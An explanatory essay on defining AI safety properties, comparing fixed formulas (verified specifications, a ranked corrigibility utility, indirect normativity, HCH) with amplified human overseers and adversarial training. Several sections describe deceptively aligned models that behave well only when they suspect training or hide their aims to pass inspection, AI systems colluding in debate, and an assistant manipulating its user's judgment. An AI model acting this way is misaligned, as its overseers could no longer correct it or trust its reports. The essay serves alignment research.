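# Defining AI safety properties by an amplified overseer's judgment instead of a fixed formula

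## What a safety guarantee asks of a model, and who says when it is met

A safety property of an AI system is a condition that the system must meet whatever else it does, such as never helping anyone build a weapon of mass destruction or never deceiving the people who run it. Anyone who wants to train a system to meet such a condition, or to check that it does, must first define the condition. Some researchers want a definition fixed in advance, written as a formula or a precise description. Others, following work that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano began in the mid-2010s, would rely on an overseer, a person or team who examines the system or its output and decides whether it meets the condition. Because an unaided person may miss what a very capable system is doing, these researchers propose giving the overseer AI tools, and they call the result an amplified overseer.

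### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting it until it scores well on many examples. Good scores support an average-case guarantee, which bounds how often the model fails on inputs like those used in training or testing. A worst-case guarantee is much stronger because it says that the model does not fail unacceptably on any input it could receive.

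For many uses, only average performance matters. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting low-stakes if no single action in it is catastrophic, and they require only good average performance there. In a high-stakes setting, one failure can be a catastrophe, so the aim is to control the worst case.

People who define a catastrophe in nearly the same words can still disagree about which events qualify. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines it as an event so bad that we would not let it happen even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano later founded, uses nearly the same definition but classes a car hitting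 a pedestrian as undesirable, not catastrophic. Its own example of a catastrophe is the destruction of all life on Earth. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the AI company Anthropic, mentions mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control.

Why do good average results leave rare catastrophes open? A small calculation in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives a feel for it. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with some fixed but unknown probability *p* at every step, independently of all other steps. It has come through *n* training steps without a single unacceptable act, and it will now run for *m* steps in the world. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the outset, the clean record shifts belief towards values near 1, and the chance of at least one unacceptable act during deployment comes out as

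*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 1% over ten thousand steps of deployment and about 50% over a million. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is pessimistic, and a developer with good reason to think failures unlikely could start from a more optimistic one. But a successful product runs far more often in use than in testing, and the calculated risk rises with use. The risk is much lower if harm requires several failures. In Hubinger's rough numerical experiments, a risk of ε for a single failure fell to about ε^*d* when *d* failures had to occur, which is one way to see why low-stakes settings are so much easier.

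All of this assumes that deployment looks just like training, which it usually doesn't. Users try things that no tester thought of, and some of them search for harmful behaviour with more resources than the testers had. ARC lists both problems and adds a worse one, that an intelligent system might avoid catastrophic behaviour whenever it suspects that it is in training. Such a system, which researchers call deceptively aligned, could build up a spotless record that is almost no guide to what it will do later. Hubinger has a related worry that, for systems that plan, training may reward acceptable behaviour and still produce a model with a different aim that happened to yield acceptable behaviour on the training examples.

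### What "acceptable" has to mean

No model can be guaranteed to perform *well* on every possible input, since any model will face problems it can't solve. Researchers therefore look for a weaker worst-case requirement, usually called acceptability. Hubinger adopts two conditions from Christiano that any notion of acceptability should satisfy. The first is that if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, "we can be happy". The second is that requiring "a model to always behave acceptably wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder."

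The two conditions are in tension. A ban on swear words would easily satisfy the second but fail the first, because a model could obey it and still do terrible things. A ban on causing any harm to anyone, however indirectly, might satisfy the first but would fail the second, since perhaps no useful model could meet it. A workable notion of safety has to fall between these two bans in strictness, but the conditions don't determine exactly how strict it should be.

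A model can be acceptable in this sense and still be useless. Hubinger writes that an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting at all, so a model that answered every request with a blank page would pass. The demand for high average reward excludes such a model, and ordinary training can meet that demand because a few blank pages do no lasting damage. The judge of acceptability therefore doesn't need to rank good answers or notice every error, only to recognise behaviour that must never occur. Hubinger suggests properties that one might want acceptability to include, such as corrigibility (roughly, that the system lets people correct it), absence of deception, and myopia (that it does not pursue aims beyond its immediate task).

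A safety guarantee must also be possible to meet. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that some way of acting never produces a catastrophic record, whatever the world does. A commenter on the post objects that this is a strong assumption if the judge looks only at outcomes, since a sufficiently hostile world could bring about the bad outcome no matter what the agent did. Christiano's description of the judge already partly answers this objection. A record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad *decision* and its observations were plausible enough that it could fairly be expected to cope. Both tests require judging what a reasonable agent would have done, and neither looks easy to write as a formula.

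### The engineering assistant and its detector

In an example from ARC, a powerful AI system, *M*, helps engineers. Given a description *x* of a project, it proposes an action, *M*(*x*). The engineers want good proposals and never want one that would cause large-scale harm, such as a plan that creates a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector, *C*, examines a proposed action and returns 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise.

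An average-case guarantee concerns the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when the project *x* is drawn from some distribution *D*. A worst-case guarantee requires *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 0 for every *x* that the assistant could receive. ARC devised the example for its work on estimating failures too rare for any search to find, and has since developed that work much further.

ARC assumes that the detector *C* has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that engineers can feasibly find a useful assistant that never sets it off. These assumptions closely resemble Christiano's two conditions, that the detector be strict enough to matter and lenient enough to allow a useful product. ARC also assumes that *C* is available during training but takes too many resources to run on every proposal afterwards. Christiano's version has the same restriction because there isn't time for a quality-control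 engineer to review each move of a system already at work. Blocking a proposal in the middle of an emergency might also be catastrophic in itself if there is no safe fallback. So the assistant has to learn to stay within the limits by itself, and the detector's verdicts are mainly useful for training and testing it beforehand.

In the toy example, *C* is just a function that gives the right answer often enough, but someone has to build it, and ARC admits that it does not know how. In *Learning with catastrophes*, the judge for a weak system can be a human who reads the record and says whether it looks catastrophic. That fails for a strong system, whose actions might be catastrophic but look harmless. For that case, Christiano proposes that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems "more competent than the system being trained", with some way of finding out what the system knows about its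 own action.

ARC's default picture is less demanding. A weaker AI that people already trust examines the stronger AI's proposals. To make up for the difference in ability, the weaker AI has more time to think, can question the stronger one about each part of its plan, uses experiments to test its claims, and flags whatever it does not understand. ARC acknowledges that this could go wrong. The weaker AI may have no chance of recognising some harmful plans, and a stronger AI that knew of them could propose one and appear benign. The weaker AI may also mistake so many harmless plans for catastrophes that its real warnings are lost among the false alarms. ARC and Christiano thus disagree about whether the judge must be more capable than the system it judges or can make up for being weaker with these advantages.

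### Three ways to amplify a judge

Amplification, broadly, is any use of AI to make a human a more capable judge. For example, a human might have to decide whether a chemical plant design proposed by the engineering assistant could cause large-scale harm.

The human might consult copies of the assistant. One copy lists every compound the plant would produce, another works out what happens if the cooling fails, and the human combines the answers. Hubinger mostly has this form in mind, in which the question goes to a person who can consult the model.

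Or the human might read critiques by a separate AI, which goes through the design and writes down what is wrong with it. The human then checks these objections instead of searching for the faults. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares this to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company but can't assess the candidates. If the candidates evaluate and criticise one another, the child may need only to verify some basic factual claims.

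In a debate, one AI argues that the design is safe, another argues that it is dangerous, and each attacks the other's case. The human then decides which AI has won. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the work of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute on protocols for such debates. Hubinger treats debate and consultation as two ends of a range, with mixtures in between.

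All three arrangements rest on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. That may be false for some tasks, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists this as one way several alignment techniques could fail together. It also lists collusion between AI systems, which would be a particular problem for critique and debate because the human relies on one AI to expose another.

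### Being safe, meeting the condition, and passing inspection

ARC's detector evaluates one action at a time. An overseer can also judge a whole model before anyone uses it. That judgment involves three separate facts about the model, each labeled here with a letter.

- *S*: the model is in fact not catastrophic. It will not do the thing that must never happen.
- *A*: the model meets the chosen condition, the acceptability predicate. For the engineering assistant this might be "it considers only the project in front of it and never tries to influence later ones".
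- *O*: the overseer thinks that the model meets the condition.

Any of these can hold without the others. An assistant that tries to influence later projects only by keeping its notes tidy for the next engineer is harmless but fails the condition (*S* without *A*). Rejecting it makes the system less useful but no less safe. An assistant that considers only the present project may still propose a doomsday device if the project calls for one (*A* without *S*). Even if the overseer did its job perfectly, disaster could follow because someone chose the wrong condition. And an assistant that is trying to influence later projects may hide this well enough to pass inspection (*O* without *A*).

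A safety argument has to connect *A*, *S* and *O*. One natural requirement is that *A* implies *S* for every model, so that the condition excludes catastrophic models. Another is that *O* implies *A*, so that any model the overseer approves meets the condition. Proponents often require this second implication only among models that satisfy *S*, because it would be very hard to build an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. They then need another reason to think that training never produces a catastrophic model, and training schemes built on amplified oversight are meant to provide one.

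### A verdict as evidence and a verdict as definition

So far, the overseer's verdict has been evidence of whether the model meets condition *A*. The condition is defined independently of the verdict, so the overseer can be wrong. It therefore makes sense to seek a second opinion, and to measure the overseer's error rate if we can sometimes learn the truth in another way.

One can instead define "unacceptable" as whatever the overseer calls unacceptable. A jury's verdict serves as both evidence and definition. It is fallible evidence about whether the accused did the deed, but it also settles whether the accused is convicted, so the jury cannot be mistaken about the conviction.

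The definitional reading is attractive because nobody has to write *A* down. If *A* is simply *O*, then *O* implies *A* trivially, and the overseer cannot approve a model that lacks *A*. But the requirement that *A* implies *S* then becomes the requirement that *O* implies *S*, which means the overseer must never approve a catastrophic model. The risk of a wrong verdict therefore remains, and the requirement has to hold for every model, including deceptive ones, which is the demand that the proponents had avoided as too strong.

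A middle course is to define acceptability by the judgment of an idealised overseer, a hypothetical one with far more time, knowledge and help than any real overseer. The real overseer's verdict is then again evidence, now of what the idealised overseer would say, and it can be wrong. One can ask whether more time or better tools bring real verdicts closer to the ideal, but it is harder to say how anyone would check, since nobody can consult the idealised overseer.

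The founding texts mix these readings. *Learning with catastrophes* states that its definition depends on an oracle that determines which records are catastrophic, which suggests that the oracle's verdict defines catastrophe. A few lines later, Christiano rejects the unaided human as the oracle because catastrophic actions could look inoffensive to a human judge. That objection makes sense only if some actions are catastrophic whatever the judge thinks of them. ARC also uses both readings. It defines a catastrophe as behaviour that must never occur in the real world, without mentioning a detector, but sets out to estimate the probability that *C* returns 1. ARC values that quantity because it is mathematically well defined once *C* has been supplied. Whether a low value means that the engineering assistant is safe depends on how well *C* identifies real catastrophes.

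## The case for a definition fixed in advance

ARC takes the catastrophe detector *C* as given. People who want a definition fixed in advance would supply *C* before anyone trains or inspects the model, so that the standard isn't open to argument when the results come in. They could write *C* as a formula, or describe an idealised overseer so precisely that its answer is a mathematical fact, even if nobody can calculate it.

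### A specification that a program can check

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that the developers of dangerous AI systems should provide a quantitative case for safety as well as a record of tests. They draw on the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after civil engineers developed a better theory of structures. They also point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

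Their scheme has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification within the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the engineering assistant, the world model would predict what happens when engineers build a proposed chemical plant, and the specification might require that the concentration of a toxic gas outside the fence never exceed some limit. The verifier would have to show that no proposal leads to a higher concentration. It doesn't matter how the developers trained the assistant, or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

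Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A proof that holds inside the model then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after a hundred steps but only 37% after a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

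They grade specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Most of these levels involve human judgment, but at different points.

| Level | Specification | Where human judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | The judges' verdicts are the standard |
| 2 | Text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | People write the text, and the AI applies it |
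| 3 | Hand-written formulas for narrow properties | Only in choosing and writing the formulas |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | In the examples that taught the networks those concepts |
| 5 | A formula that an AI assembles from many parts | Human auditors check every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Only in choosing and writing the formulas |
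| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | Only in the encoding |

At level 1, people judge each system separately. At level 5, they judge the parts of the formula once, and a program applies it from then on. At levels 2 and 4, a neural network judges the individual cases, so the written standard is fixed but its application depends on what the network learned. The grades also leave out how likely each kind of specification is to work, so a developer who has judges today but no comprehensive formula can't conclude much from a pool of judges ranking near the bottom.

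The ranking does reflect a real weakness of judges, since nobody can prove a theorem about a panel's future opinions. To use a verifier, a developer would first have to represent the panel as a mathematical object, perhaps by building a slow but accurate model of it.

### Five ranked terms for an obedient assistant

A formula can describe how a system should treat the people in charge of it without using the concept of harm. Nayebi (2025) does this for corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starting from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, the system shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not seek to press it itself, creates only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise gets on with its task. Nayebi first proves that no single ordinary reward can secure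 all five in every environment if the agent can tamper with its reward or if some catastrophic outcomes earn reward.

The proposed remedy is to give the agent five separate scores and rank them by weight:

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅, where α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0.

*U*₁ is +1 if the assistant waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. *U*₂ is negative if a move changes the chance that the off switch works. *U*₃ is +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise. *U*₄ penalises moves that change how well various other goals could still be reached, a rough measure of irreversible impact. *U*₅ measures ordinary usefulness at the task.

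The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the lower terms can make up for acting without approval. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task usefulness running from −1 to 1, an assistant that acts without approval but is honest, careful and as useful as possible scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. An assistant that waits for approval but lies, has the largest possible irreversible impact and is as useless as possible scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so waiting scores higher even in this extreme case.

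Nayebi's first theorem covers a game with one round, in which the assistant can act, wait or switch itself off. If the weights meet the stated conditions, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task. This holds no matter how poorly the human reasons. But Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be corrigible in this sense and still do harm on balance, because a human may approve a bad action. In the letters used for the engineering assistant, this is *A* without *S*. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever the available information makes acting look worse than stopping. It also assumes that stopping at once does no harm on average, which may be false in an emergency. So the formula determines how the assistant behaves towards its overseer, but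 whether the result is good still depends on the overseer.

A second theorem covers the case where the learned scores are slightly wrong and the assistant plans imperfectly. The probability of a failure in the one-round game is then at most a constant times the combined error. The third theorem extends the bound to many rounds and to assistants that create sub-agents, provided each sub-agent inherits the same five terms.

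In its first published form, this last theorem has a condition that is very hard to meet. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the assistant gives to the next round relative to the present one, and *B* is the sum of the first four weights plus the most the task can contribute. One of the margins is smaller than α₄ and *B* is larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The assistant must therefore give very little weight to future rounds. With γ that low, the bound multiplies the error by more than 400 million over ten rounds. The theorem is a step towards guarantees for long tasks, but it doesn't yet give a useful one.

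Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will *ever* break the rules. Such a program would solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program eventually stops), which is known to be impossible. An efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps. The impossibility result does not favor judged definitions over fixed ones, because Nayebi extends it to debate and other oversight protocols.

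Developers also need to measure the five terms. In the proofs, every sentence has a definite set of situations in which it is true. For real language models, Nayebi suggests scoring truthfulness by checking claims against retrieved facts, and usefulness using ordinary human feedback. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk then depends on how well developers learn and evaluate these scores.

### What a formula buys, and whether anyone can write it

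Two engineers who run the same formula on the same design get the same answer, and a regulator can run it again years later. The formula may also be quick to evaluate. A program might check a million designs overnight, while a panel of experts could take a week to judge one. This matters for verification because most existing techniques depend on fast, unlimited access to the specification.

The largest benefit of fixing the definition in advance is being able to prove that a system meets it. Finding a proof about a neural network may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. An AI could therefore search for the proof, and nobody would have to trust the AI or even understand the proof. A formula also isn't subject to fatigue, bribery or persuasion by a system more intelligent than the person who wrote it.

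A definition fixed in advance can still be wrong in ways that a capable system will exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem as Goodhart's law. A measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in. A formula can't be persuaded, but that only helps if the formula was right to begin with.

In 2018 Christiano described specification, the problem of writing the right formula, as looking at first sight like "an unfixable deal-breaker" for verification. He suggested partial ways around the problem and hoped that verification could still be useful in combination with other methods, but he didn't expect anyone to write down a definition of catastrophe.

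Even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues raise all these difficulties themselves. One of their worked examples, a household robot, has a specification that includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a phrase that someone would have to formalise.

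Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers have tried to infer a reward function from what people do or prefer, but even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several reward functions equally well. The learned function is also usually another neural network that nobody can read.

### Narrow rules for the engineering assistant

Defenders of formulas reply that safety does not require a formula for "good". Engineers already prove that a robot will avoid collisions or that a controller will keep a machine within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a set area or after a set time. They add that a whole system can have a clear safety condition even when its parts don't. For example, people can define what it means for a car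 to hit something, even though no one can define correct recognition of every object on a road. AI may also make specifications easier to write, for example by finding cases where two candidate formulas give different results, so that people can choose between the formulas.

The engineering assistant's owners could write a rule that no proposed plant may produce any compound on a list of known chemical weapons. A program could check a design against the list in seconds, and no argument from the assistant would change the result. But a harmful proposal could use a compound that nobody has listed, or describe two ordinary plants whose products are lethal when mixed.

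The owners might replace the list with a limit on how toxic the plant's products can be. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, and Dalrymple and colleagues observe that nobody can deduce these from physics alone. The rule would therefore have to rely on a predictor learned from data, which moves it from level 3 to level 4 in the table. An assistant under pressure to produce successful designs might then find compounds that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. A much stricter rule, such as a ban on storing enough of any substance to kill a person, would catch more of these designs but exclude most of the chemical industry. The ban on swear words and the ban on all harm fail in the same two ways.

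Rules about the assistant itself are easier to write without loopholes. Its owners could require that it have no access to the plant's controls, send nothing except design documents and run only on hardware that stops after a set date. These conditions hold whatever the assistant is trying to do. They would be strong protection against a system that tried to cause the harm directly, but the assistant writes plans for other people to carry out, and one of those plans could be for a doomsday device.

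Narrow formulas are worth using when the dangerous outcomes are few and known in advance. But even many such formulas together do not fully define "no large-scale harm" for an assistant that gives advice on any project.

### An idealised judge as the definition

Dalrymple and colleagues also write that a formula could define harm partly by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Whoever wrote the formula would then describe the judges instead of defining harm directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version. The utility *U*(*w*) of a possible world *w* is how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised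 process of reflection, and a powerful AI should choose the action that maximises the expected value of *U*.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define "an idealised process of reflection" mathematically. The definition starts with *H*, the mathematical model of one person's brain that best explains a set of brain measurements. It then places *H* in a simulated environment, *T*, with a computer of unlimited power. The simulated person can make the surroundings pleasant, create a community of other minds to help, and spend as long as necessary working out what matters. At the end, the process returns a number, which the AI's goal is to maximise.

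The AI would never run this simulation, but Christiano hoped it could still reason about *U*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", an exact number that nobody can calculate by brute force but that mathematicians can say a good deal about. If people can predict that the simulated person would object to torture, an AI as intelligent as they are should be able to predict it too.

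Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution, but he claimed it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not *obviously* have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a short post announcing the essay, he warned against running an AI with these values and recommended the definition because "at least it is pinned down precisely". People can criticise a precise proposal one step at a time, as readers of that post did.

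One reader showed that a definition can be exact and still useless to the AI. In the reader's example, the brain measurements are replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The definition could begin with a brute-force search for the data that match the code, so it would still pick out the same person and the same *U*. But an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing from the definition about what that person values. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of one another, or simply ask people. The reader doubted that an early AI could do either, and wondered how anyone would answer its questions without a formal definition of a word like "torture". Christiano's hope remains possible but uncertain, because it depends on the AI connecting an abstract formula to the people around it.

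Other objections concern the simulated person. Someone alone with an infinitely powerful computer might become resentful or mad, or settle into permanent amusement. Christiano himself remarked that anyone in that position would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every technical choice in the model is also a moral one. For example, leaving hunger out of the simulation would make the person more charitable, but someone who has never been hungry may have less sympathy for people who are. Fixing the definition in advance means making all these choices before seeing their consequences.

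### Hugh and his copies

Christiano later proposed an idealised judge who lives a more ordinary life. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in 2016, describes a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called the whole arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". At the time, he thought it the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

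Suppose Hugh has to decide whether a proposed chemical plant could cause large-scale harm. He asks the machine which compounds the plant would produce and what would happen if its cooling failed. A copy of Hugh receives the second question and divides it again, perhaps into one question about the reactor and another about the storage tanks. Eventually the questions become easy enough to answer without help, and the copies pass their answers back up. If Hugh and his copies passed each question on unchanged, the chain would never end and no question would be answered.

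In a discussion of the post, a reader asked what a limited version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought each, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that a suitable person could use this much help to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he admitted that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. No one in the tree would have more than a day, however many people were in it, so the value of HCH depends on how much hard thinking can be done in small pieces.

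HCH is also less exact than it looks, because more than one pattern of answers can satisfy the definition if the questions don't always get smaller. The same reader imagined an answer so persuasive that anyone who read it would repeat it. If every copy of Hugh gave that answer, they would all be answering as the definition requires, so a definition that was supposed to be fixed still depends on whether the judge can be persuaded. Christiano agreed that the definition has a class of solutions in this case, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

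### Making the world good, or making the user think so

By 2026 ARC's work on estimating rare failures had made the need for a definition more pressing. An ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, listed "something to align to" among the things its plan still lacks. This should be a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, but it does not have to be fast or practical. ARC hopes to make its estimates by analysing a model's internal structure, but it still has to define what it is estimating.

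The researcher doesn't expect a short list of rules to work, since people have tried for a very long time to find one that captures morality and haven't succeeded. He prefers a modest form of indirect normativity, in which the AI would keep its user safe, help the user learn about the world, and leave the hard questions to the user's future self. A future self in the real world is a less exotic judge than a simulated brain with an infinite computer, and probably easier for an AI to predict. But he calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects nobody will be able to test methods for it for years.

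A serious problem with using a future self as the judge is that the AI can influence it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. An advanced agent of this kind could get the answers that suited it by choosing whom to ask and by asking certain questions when people were tired. The agent would then have chosen its own values, even though every answer was genuine.

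ARC's researcher has in mind a remedy called decoupled feedback, in which the AI gets no credit for changing the judge's mind in its own favour. Suppose the engineering assistant can propose either of two plants. The first is safe, and the user would later rate it 7 out of 10. The second is dangerous but comes with a campaign of reassuring reports, after which the user would rate it 9. If the assistant maximises the later rating, it chooses the dangerous plant. Decoupled feedback could instead use the rating the user would give each outcome if they knew the facts about it but had never seen the campaign. The dangerous plant might then get 2, and the assistant would choose the safe one.

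Excluding the effects of manipulation is hard in general because honest teaching changes people's minds too. The reason to defer to a future self is that they will have learned something, partly with the AI's help. A rule that ignored every change of mind the AI caused would discard that learning along with the manipulation. ARC's researcher treats distinguishing between improving the world and improving the user's opinion of it as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve. One hope is a method for detecting when a result looks good for the wrong reason, for instance because someone has hacked the cameras. He says he cannot even begin to explain how such a method would work.

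The simulated judge of 2012 has an advantage here, since the AI can't use reports or well-timed questions to influence people in a hypothetical environment. This protection is incomplete, because the simulated people might choose to run a copy of the AI to see what it would do, and readers of Christiano's post debated whether they could do that safely. The judge's isolation also prevents anyone from asking it questions.

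The same is true of HCH, and it matters when training a model. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the essay, compares two targets. The model could aim for the score HCH would give its output, or for the score given by a human who consults the model. Christiano thought the first much more likely to produce good actions. But conventional training needs feedback on those scores, and nobody can supply HCH's. Unlike HCH, a user's future self will exist one day, but too late to approve the chemical plant the engineers want to build this year. Someone in the present has to estimate what the ideal judge would say, using whatever help is available.

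## The case for letting an amplified overseer decide

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) relies on a judge who can answer questions while a model is in training, which an idealised judge can't do. The developers need only a person or team who can read a record of what the system did and decide whether it was catastrophic, so nobody has to write a definition of catastrophe. Training then uses those decisions to produce a system that avoids catastrophes on its own.

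### Training against an oracle

In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes. For the engineering assistant, an episode might be one project, from the first request to the finished design. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers also have an oracle that labels transcripts as catastrophic or not. The oracle can also label invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has worked on a real project.

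The two measures of success are the probability that the agent produces a catastrophic transcript in real use and the total reward it earns if it never does. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Christiano only requires the agent to earn as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, because the best policy overall might take catastrophic risks.

If the oracle could answer an unlimited number of questions, the developers could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode and show the oracle the transcripts. Whenever the oracle marked one, they would add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, lower than any ordinary episode can earn, and restart the search. They would begin the real episode only after a complete search in which the oracle marked nothing. Christiano calls this hardening the agent.

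Christiano states that this loop must end. Suppose there is a safe policy, one that the oracle never marks in any environment. Each marked transcript earns the agent −1 where the safe policy would have earned at least 0, so the agent falls at least one point further behind. A competent learning algorithm does not keep falling behind a fixed policy at a steady rate. Suppose, for example, that it falls behind by at most 10√*T* points over *T* attempts. After *k* marked transcripts in a row it is at least *k* points behind, so *k* ≤ 10√*k*, and *k* is at most 100. Real episodes can add to the number of corrections, because the agent may earn more than the safe policy in them, which offsets later losses. Christiano's limit is the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

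The argument doesn't require a formula for catastrophe. It proves only that the oracle would mark nothing the agent does as catastrophic, which doesn't guarantee that the agent is harmless.

The exhaustive search makes the procedure impossible to run. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10^300 possible hundred-word project descriptions. Christiano therefore replaces the search with a second AI, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. It invents a project, answers the assistant's questions, and wins if the oracle marks the transcript. Before each real project, the developers run these games until the assistantgets through *N* in a row without the adversary winning. If the adversary wins, the transcript is added to the assistant's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with +1, and the count restarts. This is a form of adversarial training,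 which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Adversarial training works only as well as the adversary searches, and Christiano did not think it could succeed on its own.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

The argument that hardening ends works only if a safe policy exists, which depends on what the oracle evaluates. If the oracle judged only outcomes, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah's objection about hostile worlds would apply. Every policy would fail in some environment, so no safe policy would exist and the loop would never end.

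Christiano's two tests for marking a transcript avoid this by having the oracle judge the agent's decision. An assistant that designs a sound plant passes even if someone later bombs the plant. Shah suspected that the oracle would then be judging whether the actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad. In that case the training would produce what he called "robust corrigibility", a weaker property than never letting a catastrophe happen. Another reader pointed out that an agent held responsible for every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and preparing for them, leaving less for its actual task, so it needs some leeway.

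Shah's point supports relying on an overseer's judgment rather than a formula. Courts ask much the same question about human engineers when they decide, case by case, whether an engineer should have known that a design was dangerous.

To decide whether the assistant made a catastrophically bad decision, the oracle has to know what the assistant knew. Suppose the assistant has worked out that two of the plant's by-products react violently, but the analyst reading the transcript has never heard of the reaction and approves the design. More training won't correct the mistake, because the loop only removes behaviour that the oracle marks. This is why Christiano wants a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. The team must also have solved what he calls the informed oversight problem, which is how to give the overseer access to everything the model knows that bears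 on its output.

### Recognising what nobody can define

In 2018 Christiano restated the goal as finding a model that never gives an output the overseer "would diagnose as catastrophically bad". He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended. Even a serious leak at a plant is a benign failure in this sense if the assistant caused it by misreading a pressure table, but it is malign if the assistant planned it.

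The distinction isn't always clear. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the system applies all its intelligence to something people don't want, so a small mistake produces a malign failure. He hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour would make the distinction clearer, but he called this highly speculative.

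He thought a strong overseer could realistically recognise a malign failure when shown the input and output together. In his view, researchers had been too pessimistic about reliability, partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

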